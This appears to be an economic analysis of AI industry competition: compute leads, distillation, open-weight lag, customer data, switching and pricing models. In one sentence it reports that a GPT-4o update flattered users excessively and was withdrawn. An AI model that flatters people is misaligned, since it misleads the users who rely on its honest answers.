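This is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because OpenAI's extra compute was worth only about two months of progress, roughly the usual time between releases. A good decision about what to work on could easily outweigh that, and Anthropic made one with Claude Code, its programming agent, which it released two months before OpenAI had anything comparable.

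Anthropic's revenue also doesn't follow the index closely. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first in August 2026, but Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers disliking Opus 5 and the two models before it, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Investors reacted as though compute had stopped mattering. R1 came close to o1 but did not fully match it, as the forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found on its own set of unusual programming problems. Epoch AI also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

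DeepSeek has since fallen further behind. Its best model in October 2026 scored 26 points below the leader and four below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released on 16 July 2026, is the better recent case. It debuted in third place, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and three points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). That was a strong result for a developer with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute.

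Some of that closeness came from the tests. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, dropping some older tests and relying much more on private ones, the gap between the best model overall and the best from an open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still had the top score, 67%, on one test of work in a computer terminal. But it scored 37% on very hard academic questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, passed none of its attempts on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%. Surge AI sells training data to developers, so it gains from showing that models have weaknesses, but it gave every developer's models the same test.

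We would expect this kind of unevenness from a developer that has too little compute to be good at everything and concentrates on the skills that well-known tests measure. That can be a sensible way to use its compute, but it makes the developer look closer to the frontier than it is.

### How a developer with less compute catches up

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how a developer could catch up with a leader that has ten times as much compute. A method helps the developer catch up only if it benefits that developer more than the leader.

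One way to compete with less compute is to invent better methods. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has processed so far. It also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt at a problem against the model's other attempts at the same problem. Scarcity may encourage this kind of work, because a developer with a small training run loses less if a risky idea fails. Even so, Epoch AI points out that most of the big advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

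Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that a method works is valuable because a developer can then put its whole effort into it. But even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leaders also copy from their followers' published papers and open-weight models.

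Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies, but the leading developers can pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek pays about half as much after adjusting for the cost of living.

Distillation is the method that most clearly helps developers that are behind. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce them. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments that made those answers good. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers. In the table, active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

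| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the tiny distilled models keep most of R1's skill at the easier mathematics, but they lose much more of it on hard problems. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed severalfold for the science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more for the easier mathematics. Results on the easier mathematics alone therefore understate how much compute matters.

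Distillation also takes little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and according to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5 in August 2026, that would cost $2.5 million, less than 2% of the $142 million that MiniMax spent on research and training compute in nine months.

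Distillation has limits. A model has to learn long, complicated tasks largely through its own trial and error, and this reinforcement learning takes compute. The leaders can also restrict access to their best models to make them harder to distill. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, mainly to prevent misuse, but the restriction also makes the model harder to distill. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

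The lag between models supports that guess. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about eleven months behind. The best open-weight models come mostly from developers with about that share, but they trail by only about four months on Epoch AI's index. Effective compute grows by a factor of 2.2 in four months, so copying, distillation and cleverness together seem to have made up the remaining factor of about 4.5. This calculation is crude, but it agrees with the result Epoch AI reached by a different method.

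### Leads that leaders renew faster than rivals copy them

The lag has grown slightly since Epoch AI's earlier measurement, but over a longer period it has shrunk a lot. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 but only about seven months to match GPT-4o, which DeepSeek V3 did in December 2024 by SemiAnalysis's composite of test scores. The lag also varies by skill. It was six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven in visual reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

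These figures measure how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open one, not how long open models will need to reach today's frontier. In June 2026, for example, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months old, while the best closed model scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

Nicolas argues that the leaders replace each model as it loses its advantage. If a leader releases a model every two months and followers need four months to match each one, the leader always has two unmatched models. A customer who always wants the best model then never has a reason to leave, even though each model's lead lasts only four months. The record so far fits this. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have never been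 less than four months behind.

But unlike a moat, the lead is expensive to maintain and has to be renewed about three times a year. If 60% of Anthropic's compute goes to research and training, staying ahead for four months costs it about $8 billion at its third-quarter rate. If it stopped spending that money, its advantage over open-weight models would be mostly gone by the following spring.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share the lead over developers with a tenth of the compute, and are usually within weeks of one another. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move their work to whichever has just released the better model. Customers pay several times more per token for closed models, but the leaders have to compete with each other for that money. On the two-year test, Meta and xAI had the money and came within a few points of the frontier in about a year. Renewing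 the lead protects the leaders from followers with far less money, but doesn't necessarily protect them from each other.

### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

xAI's case suggests that know-how matters as well as compute. How much of one can replace the other is a question that economists ask about any two inputs, and they answer it with the elasticity of substitution. For AI research it measures how much more compute per researcher a developer uses when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers. An elasticity above 1 means that the two can replace each other fairly easily. An elasticity near 0 means that developers need them in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

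Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that research output follows a standard formula,

output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is research compute, L is research labor, a is the weight on compute, and the elasticity σ equals 1 / (1 − ρ). If developers choose the cheapest mix of the two, the formula implies that

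ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(pay per researcher ÷ price of compute)

so σ is the slope of a line through the data.

Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58. When compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, developers use about six times as much of it per researcher, so the two look like good substitutes. They then tried a version based on the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the size of a frontier model. That gave −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that researchers can't replace compute at all.

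The two versions give different results because frontier models grew. Suppose the price of compute halves and developers buy six times as much per researcher, but the frontier model becomes six times larger. Each researcher can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs three times as much. Measured in chip-hours, compute got cheaper and developers used far more of it, which suggests a high elasticity. But the price of an experiment tripled and the number per researcher stayed the same, which suggests an elasticity of zero.

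The consequences for a follower are very different. If compute and labor have equal weight, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match its rate of discovery as follows:

| Elasticity | Researchers needed, compared with the leader |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1, as Cotra assumes | 10 times as many |
| 0 | No number is enough |

At DeepSeek's pay rates, a developer could hire between 1.75 and 3.5 times as many junior researchers as OpenAI for the same money. If the estimate of 2.58 were right, low pay alone could roughly make up for a tenfold shortage of research compute, although the developer would still have a smaller final training run.

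Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. Scaling laws are evidence that they often do, but some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and a developer finds out only by running the large experiment. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the data can't settle it. They cover only four companies, which bought more compute in those years partly because investors gave them more money, and the regression would wrongly count the effect of that money as a response to lower prices.

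### When AI does the research

If AI models did all of the research, labor would run on chips. A developer with ten times the compute could run ten times as many AI researchers and still give each one as many experiments. In the formula above, K and L would both be ten times as large, so output would be too, whatever the elasticity. A follower could no longer make up for a shortage of chips with more or cheaper people. Know-how would still matter, since a better model does more research per chip, but that know-how would come largely from compute.

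AI is still some way from doing all the research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Those tasks mostly involve analysing and explaining the AI industry, so they are weaker evidence about training models, where METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. People evidently still do the parts of research that AI does badly, and good researchers are very valuable as long as that is true.

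A developer with few chips can also buy tokens from the leaders and use their models to do AI research, much as DeepSeek or Moonshot might buy tokens for distillation. It would pay the leader's price for that labor instead of the leader's cost, and it would get each model only after release. Anthropic's own researchers can use a new model for weeks or months before its release. If that head start speeds up the next model, the four-month lag would tend to grow.

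### How much seven cases can prove

Only five developers have proper compute estimates. The correlation between their rank in compute and their rank on the index is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on whether Meta or SpaceXAI is ahead. Ranking five developers at random would produce a correlation at least that high between one time in nine and one time in six. The compute ranks are also uncertain, because Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic overlap so much that any of the three could have had the most in December 2025. The models in the table came out almost a year later, and by then Anthropic had bought much more compute.

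Developers with successful models can buy more compute. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026. If the forecasts are right, someone comparing the two then would find similar compute and similar models, and might conclude that compute had produced the quality. But Anthropic's growth in compute came at least partly from the quality of its models, since customers who liked them paid for most of the new chips.

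xAI and Meta are better evidence on this point. Musk's investors paid for xAI's chips and advertisers paid for Meta's, so neither company got its compute by already having a good model. Both fell behind with it, which is hard to explain if compute decides the outcome. Both also got back to within a few points of the frontier fairly quickly, which DeepSeek, with perhaps a fifth of their compute or less, did not. The reading that fits all seven cases is that a developer needs compute on roughly the leaders' scale to stay at the frontier, and that above that level other things decide who is first. On that reading the premise is wrong about differences of up to about twofold and close to right about tenfold ones.

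The next year should test how much compute know-how and copying can replace. On Patel's figures, Anthropic will end 2026 with 25 to 50 times the capacity of a typical leading Chinese developer. If followers can still make up only a factor of about 4.5, they should fall nine months to a year behind during 2027. If they are still only four months behind at the end of that year, know-how and copying can replace far more compute than the cases so far suggest.

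## Whether data, products and distribution protect a developer better than compute

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have compute on roughly the same scale, so it can't explain why one of them earns more than another. People who doubt that compute is a developer's main protection against rivals usually credit customer data, products that customers build their work around, or distribution, meaning the customers a company can already reach, for example through an app on their phones. Their best argument is that a rival with enough money can order chips but not the records of a billion people's conversations, a tool that a company's programmers already use all day, or the Android operating system. Others reply that customers will still switch to a better model. The test for each advantage is whether a rival with as much money would still be behind after two years.

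### Learning from customers

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models how customer data might give a firm a lasting edge. In data-enabled learning, a firm improves its product by studying how customers use it, and the better product attracts more customers, who bring more data. Google Maps learns across users, since data from each driver's phone improves the traffic forecast for all the others. Google's Nest thermostat learns about one user, so it gets better at heating that user's house but not the neighbors' houses.

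In the model, two firms compete for the same customers year after year, and a firm's product is worth

value to a customer = s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value before any learning, and N is the number of years the firm has served customers. The learning term f(N) rises until the firm can learn nothing more from customer data. If the firm's learning is specific to each user, N is the number of years that user has been a customer. Either firm can sell below cost to get data.

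Suppose a chatbot is worth $100 a year before it learns from customer data, and each year of data adds $10, up to $30. An established firm has already gained the full $30, while a newcomer is starting from zero. To win customers, the newcomer has to undercut the established firm by $30 in the first year, $20 in the second and $10 in the third. The two products are then equally good, so competition leaves the newcomer no profit with which to recover the $60. The newcomer could catch up, but nobody would fund it, so the established firm can keep charging $30 above cost.

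Now suppose the newcomer has trained a better model, and its chatbot is worth $110 before any learning. The newcomer loses $20 per customer in the first year and $10 in the second, breaks even in the third, and earns $10 a year from then on. That is worthwhile for any investor who requires a return of about 23% a year or less. Data therefore protects a leader from rivals whose models are no better than its own, but not from a rival with a better model and patient investors.

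Hagiu and Wright found that the same comparison decides who wins when firms learn only about individual customers, but that the winner earns less. The longer a customer stays with a firm, the more expensive it is to win away. Customers who foresee this have reason to want the other firm to stay competitive, so the winner has to offer them a lower price. This kind of learning also doesn't help a firm win new customers, who have no history with any firm, and most companies that will be buying AI in five years are probably spending little on it now.

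Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can't* quotes an article in which Hagiu told managers much the same. He considers it "usually wrong" to assume, as many executives do, that customer data will eventually marginalize their competitors.

### What usage data adds to a language model

If data from more users made language models much better, the developers with the most users should have pulled ahead. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Anthropic has about 40 million customers besides its 11,900 large ones, according to Sacra, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 was three points ahead of OpenAI's best model on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Anthropic may have better data, because a programmer's working session probably teaches a model more than a request for a recipe does. In that case, the kind of data matters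 more than the number of users.

Contracts also prevent developers from using much of the best data. Business customers worry about sending their code and documents to a company that might later compete with them, and OpenAI and Anthropic point to enterprise terms that forbid misusing this material, according to Semafor. Users' opinions are also an unreliable guide for training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people excessively, partly blaming a new training signal based on users' ratings.

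Usage data helps most in programming, because a developer can check whether code works. For a long time, Cursor mainly resold other companies' models inside its coding tool, before it built its own on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. According to its *Composer* page, Cursor also puts a version of the model into the product, trains it further with programmers' reactions as the reward, and releases an improved version several times a day.

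The next model, Composer 2.5, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, an eighth of Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5. So Cursor, a company with its own product, came close to the frontier in coding, the one skill its customers paid for.

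It is harder to tell how much of this came from customers' data. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model began to solve most of its training problems and needed harder ones, so Cursor trained it on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a real codebase, the model has to restore it, and the codebase's tests check the result. Anyone with chips and public code can produce tasks like these, so this part of the training is easy to copy.

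Cursor's plans for its next model also suggest that it thought compute was holding it back, since it already had the usage data. It announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

A rival can also buy data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favors light regulation, argues that data doesn't keep newcomers out because developers can get training data openly or commercially. That seems right for most training material, including tasks written by experts, which companies such as Surge AI sell. It is less clear for records of how people use a particular product, which nobody sells.

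Learning about one user is more likely to protect a developer. Anthropic's Claude for Legal starts by asking a legal team about its negotiating rules, risk tolerance, house style and approval process, then uses the answers in all its later work. Emerging Europe's *Claude for Legal arrives* calls this interview the moat. But a competitor can ask the team the same questions, so the team would lose perhaps a few days' work by switching.

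Larger companies have more to lose from switching models. According to Fideres, an economic consultancy, connections to other software and internal procedures build up around one model until a competitor has to be dramatically better to be worth switching to. Fideres also thinks that AI tools could weaken this effect, which is plausible because coding agents are good at rewriting software to work with a different supplier. Anthropic has made it easier for its customers to leave by publishing the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to a company's data and tools that other developers' models can also use.

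### How coding agents moved revenue

A coding agent reads a company's code, edits it and runs tests until a task is done, which takes far more tokens than a chat. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI released a command-line version of its own agent, Codex, in April and a cloud version in May. By October, The Information was reporting that Codex had pulled ahead in some respects and that its use among developers was catching up. OpenAI therefore took about eight months to make a competitive product, well within the two years.

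Customers then shifted their spending towards Anthropic anyway. Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, can see which AI developers its clients pay. In early December 2025, OpenAI took 60% of the money that first-time buyers of AI tools spent with OpenAI and Anthropic. The split was even by early January, and Anthropic was taking more than 73% by mid-March, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Ramp's clients include many start-ups, and first-time buyers may choose differently from companies that already have a supplier, but a swing of 33 points in about fifteen weeks is very fast for business software.

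Codex had caught up before the swing began, so Claude Code's design probably wasn't the main cause. Buyers were more likely following Anthropic's newer models. By the spring, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown fivefold in five months to nearly $50 billion, passing OpenAI's, according to The Information, as cited by The Decoder.

OpenAI has since recovered a lot of ground. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion in October, while Sacra estimated Anthropic's at $80 billion at the end of that month. The July estimates implied about $35 billion for OpenAI, but they came from different sources, so its actual growth may be smaller. The recovery followed a price cut of more than 80% on one of OpenAI's models. Anthropic had also given OpenAI an opening by refusing further discounts to large customers that had used up their purchased tokens, according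 to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

Owning a tool that programmers already used didn't give much protection either. Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot both had many users before Claude Code existed, but Claude Code passed both in revenue, despite Microsoft's money and access to companies.

### When a developer competes with its customers

Cursor was also one of Anthropic's customers, and other companies that build on Claude have been in the same position. Dylan Field, chief executive of the design company Figma, said that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp and has long bought from Anthropic, said that a single winner among model developers could "stomp their customers".

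The clearest recent example is in law. In February 2026 Anthropic released a Claude add-on that reviews contracts and flags risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the release as a warning to companies whose product is little more than a wrapper around someone else's model. In May Anthropic released twelve more add-ons, covering areas such as corporate and employment law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) reported that the company wanted to become a major direct supplier of legal technology.

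Spellbook, which sells software that drafts and reviews contracts inside Microsoft Word, was a heavy user of Claude. According to a customer story published by Anthropic, it has 5,000 customers in 80 countries, and its agents review about 530,000 contracts a month using roughly 15 different Claude set-ups. According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November 2026 that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered its market.

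If a company with that much built on Claude could move most of its spending within months, other software companies probably can too. Spellbook's customers had no particular reason to notice which model processed their contracts. Spellbook's product did more to protect it from its supplier than Claude did to keep Spellbook's spending at Anthropic.

Anthropic's entry may even have helped Spellbook. Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* quotes Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, as saying that demonstrations to lawyers rose from about 200 a week in December to 450 after the news about Claude for Legal. Stevenson has an interest in saying so, and the figures count demonstrations rather than sales.

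After moving to OpenAI, Spellbook still had a supplier that competed with it. Two months before the move, OpenAI had released a legal version of GPT-6 Astra, which it offers both to law firms and to companies that sell them software (OpenAI, *Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). OpenAI has been friendlier to the software companies, at least so far. Harvey and Legora, two of Spellbook's competitors, can build on the legal model, and the launch included 26 ChatGPT add-ons from legal software companies (Ambrogi, *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, 2026).

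A developer can also cut off a customer. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reports that this was 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed. For a company in Cursor's position, having its own model is partly insurance against a cutoff, and open-weight models make one much cheaper to develop.

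### Reach and revenue

OpenAI and Google reach far more people than Anthropic, but that has not given them a matching share of the money:

| Developer | Users or customers | Annualised revenue, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion users a week | About $70 billion |
| Google (Gemini app) | More than 1 billion users a month | – |
| Anthropic | About 40 million customers, and 11,900 large ones | About $80 billion |

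The user counts are not quite comparable. Gemini's monthly count includes people who use it only once in the month, so ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is larger than it looks. Anthropic's figure counts customers who brought in revenue and leaves out people who use Claude for free.

OpenAI and Anthropic together take 86% of corporate spending on AI, so Google has at most 14%. The Deep View's *OpenAI leads SMB as Anthropic wins enterprise* reported that 36.8% of Ramp's clients paid OpenAI, 16.7% paid Anthropic and only 4.3% paid Google. That understates how many use Gemini, because many businesses get it free with Google's office software. Google makes some money from Gemini through subscriptions to that software, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

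A developer's revenue no longer tracks its number of users, mainly because most individuals pay a flat fee or nothing, while companies pay by the token and each employee can run several agents for hours. In August 2026, the top 1% of companies on Ramp spent $7,205 per employee per month, according to Tunguz, about 360 times the price of a $20 subscription. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

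Revenue per customer gives some idea of the difference. Anthropic's large customers brought in an average of $2.2 million each over twelve months, and its 40 million smaller ones about $230 each. OpenAI gets less than half its revenue from individuals, which works out to less than $30 a year for each weekly user, most of whom pay nothing. Its advertising brings in about 83 cents per user a year. Free users also cost money to serve.

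Tunguz argues that "Distribution has become the moat". He thinks models have become interchangeable, so a developer should control the interface customers use, resell whichever models are best, and collect data on which model suits which task. As a partner at the venture capital firm Theory Ventures, he may have a financial interest in this view, because start-ups that buy models instead of training them do better if models are cheap and interchangeable. Some evidence does support him. OpenAI has begun reselling open-weight models through a partner, which makes little sense for a company that expects its own model to be the best at everything.

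But OpenAI had the industry's widest distribution while it was losing its revenue lead, and by Tunguz's own account it needed a steep price cut to win back share. This suggests that companies buying tokens care more about quality and price than about whose app they already know.

Distribution protects a developer much better among individuals. Google has had a chatbot since 2023, has more money than OpenAI, and can put Gemini into its search engine, web browser and Android phones. Gemini's app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to October 2026, while ChatGPT went from just over 800 million weekly users to OpenAI's total of 1.2 billion, according to PPC Land, Tech.eu and OpenAI. Both grew by about half, so Google was not catching up. ChatGPT's lead among individuals has lasted more than two years against Google, so it passes the two-year test.

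OpenAI's reach still isn't a moat in the full sense, because the company doesn't earn above-normal profit from it. It could become one if advertising in chatbots ever becomes as valuable as advertising in search, but Google's reach would then be worth more too.

### How easily customers switch

The best early evidence on switching comes from Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, who collected daily figures for 249 models on OpenRouter between 11 January and 11 April 2025. Fradkin compared how much people used rival models before and after three releases:

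| New model | Release | Use of other models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February | No comparable model lost use |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell; OpenAI's, DeepSeek's and Meta's models showed no obvious change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | No obvious change |

Customers took up each new model quickly, and its use settled within a few weeks. The only model that clearly lost customers to these releases was Anthropic's own previous model. If all models were interchangeable, each release should have taken customers from its closest rivals. Claude also kept its customers although it cost $3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60.4% on a programming test, against 72.9% for Gemini. Fradkin concluded that models differ horizontally as well as vertically. Horizontal differentiation means that buyers disagree about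 which product is better, so they choose differently even at equal prices.

Fradkin also found multihoming, the use of several models or providers at once, in two programming tools and two chat apps. But an app can appear to multihome even if none of its users do, for example if half of them choose only Claude and the other half only Gemini.

OpenRouter's rapid growth also makes the results on substitution hard to interpret. Its traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the study, so a model could lose customers to a rival without its total usage falling. Gemini 2.5 Pro was free at first, with usage limits. Fradkin acknowledges that OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately programmers and people who chat with fictional characters, and that the data leave out ChatGPT and Cursor.

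*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the early study, using a full year of OpenRouter data and adding records from companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of these companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50%. Most companies using several models still did more than 90% of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues think most were trying out other models rather than dividing their work between them.

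This is weak evidence that customers are fairly loyal, because Azure didn't sell Anthropic's models during the period, and the only widely used models it did sell were OpenAI's. Many of the companies in the data were probably choosing between two OpenAI models. The figures give little indication of whether they also bought from Anthropic directly.

The OpenRouter data for the rest of 2025 suggest less loyalty. Anthropic had about half of all tokens early in the year, Google overtook it, and then xAI took a large share from both after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. Customers stayed with a developer longer than with any one of its models, and programmers moved from one Claude model to the next for much of the year, but the lead still changed twice in twelve months. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy,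 so companies that buy directly from developers probably switch more slowly.

Anthropic's contracts let many of those direct customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports. According to Anthropic's accounts, these customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September 2026, which is less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Most of next year's revenue therefore depends on purchases that customers have not yet committed to.

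Anthropic has so far kept its customers. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier, including any who have since left, now spend about nine times as much as a group. Total revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, so if the retention figure covers a similar period, roughly three quarters of the revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier.

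That growth is extraordinary, but it doesn't mean customers are locked in. Retention would also be 900% if customers who brought in a tenth of the earlier revenue had left and the rest had spent ten times as much. A customer that spends nine times as much with Anthropic may also be spending ten times as much with OpenAI. The average gives most weight to the biggest customers, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In a market growing this fast, high retention mostly shows that customers found more work for the models. A better test of lock-in will come when total spending stops growing quickly and developers have to take customers from one another.

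### Where compute counts and where the rest does

Compute and these other advantages often work together. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, compute raises the value of the product before any learning, and customers' data adds to it afterwards. A good product also brings in money for more chips, as Anthropic's coding agents have done.

How much each advantage matters depends on the customer. Demirer and colleagues matched OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025 with the models' capability scores. Programming used the most capable models, with an average score of 0.51, and translation used the least capable, with an average of 0.32. Translation customers paid about 17 cents per million input tokens. Most traffic of any kind went to models well below the best available. Compute therefore matters most in programming and other long, difficult work, where a slightly better model saves highly paid employees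 a lot of time. For routine work such as translation, a model that is several months old is good enough, so a developer gains little from having the most research compute.

Among individual users, familiarity with ChatGPT has so far mattered more than differences between models, which most people would struggle to notice. In software for a single profession, a company that understands its customers' work can switch the underlying model, as Spellbook did. But frontier developers earn most of their money from companies, and increasingly from agents that do long tasks, where a better model matters most.

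SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gives a rough idea of the relative value of product and compute. SpaceX had spare chips, while Cursor had customers, usage data and a cheap model, but too few chips to train a large one. SpaceX paid $60 billion, more than the roughly $45 billion it had expected from its original contract to rent chips to Anthropic. Cursor has since become Grok Build, which competes with Claude Code. According to State of AI, Anthropic kept supplying Cursor with models after OpenAI gave notice that it would stop, and was adding capacity to do so while renting compute from SpaceX.

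## How capacity and close substitutes set the price

When customers can move their spending to another developer within months, developers have to compete on quality and price. How low prices go depends mainly on how much capacity developers have built and how good the next-best model is. Economists have exact results about both factors, and the results differ enough that they can be tested against past prices.

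### Two developers and one market

Suppose two developers sell equally good models, and the price falls as they sell more:

price = 10 − total quantity

Customers use 10 units at a price of 0 and none at a price of 10. Each unit of capacity costs 1, and once a developer has it, serving customers costs nothing more. This is a fair simplification for rented chips, because the developer owes the rent whether or not the chips are in use. A developer with no competitors would build 4.5 units, charge 5.50 and make a profit of 20.25.

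Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, argued in 1883 that two sellers of the same product would compete away all their profit. If one developer charges 5, the other can charge 4.99 and take every customer. The undercutting continues until the price equals marginal cost, below which each extra sale loses money. In the example, marginal cost is 0 if the developers already have the capacity and 1 if they can order it after customers sign up. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because two sellers don't eliminate profit in most industries. The argument assumes identical products, customers who always choose the cheapest, and enough capacity for either seller to serve everyone.

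Bertrand was reviewing an 1838 book by Cournot, whose firms choose quantities instead of prices. If its rival supplies y, a developer that supplies x makes a profit of

x × (10 − x − y) − x

which is largest when x = (9 − y) / 2. Both developers are doing the best they can only when each supplies 3, which gives a price of 4 and a profit of 9 each.

Both developers would earn more if each built 2 units, because the price would be 6 and each would make a profit of 10. But either one could then raise its profit to 12.25 by building 3.5 units instead, which would lower the price to 4.50 and its rival's profit to 7. To stay at 2 units each, they would need an enforceable agreement, which competition law forbids.

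Cournot's model has a weakness here, because it assumes that firms choose a quantity to sell and accept whatever price clears the market. AI developers post a price and serve whoever comes, which seems much closer to Bertrand's model.

### Capacity first, price second

Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, showed that price competition can lead to the Cournot outcome if firms build capacity before they set prices. In their model, two firms choose capacity at the same time, see what the other has built, and then name prices. Customers go to the cheaper firm until it reaches capacity. In the only equilibrium outcome, each firm builds the Cournot quantity and charges the Cournot price.

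With 3 units each and a price of 4, both developers sell everything they can produce. A developer that cuts its price gains nothing, because it has no chips left to serve the customers it would attract. One that raises its price to 5 keeps only the customers its rival can't serve, so it sells 2 units and takes in 10 instead of 12. With 10 units each, either developer could serve the whole market, so each gains customers by undercutting the other, and the price falls to 0.

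In between, no single price is stable. If both developers have 5 units, each wants to undercut the other to fill its idle chips. But once prices are low enough, a developer earns more by raising its price and serving the customers left over when its rival is full. Kreps and Scheinkman show that each firm then picks its price at random within a range, so that its rival can't be sure of undercutting it. Their formulas give the following results for the example:

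| Capacity of each developer | Price | Average revenue of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
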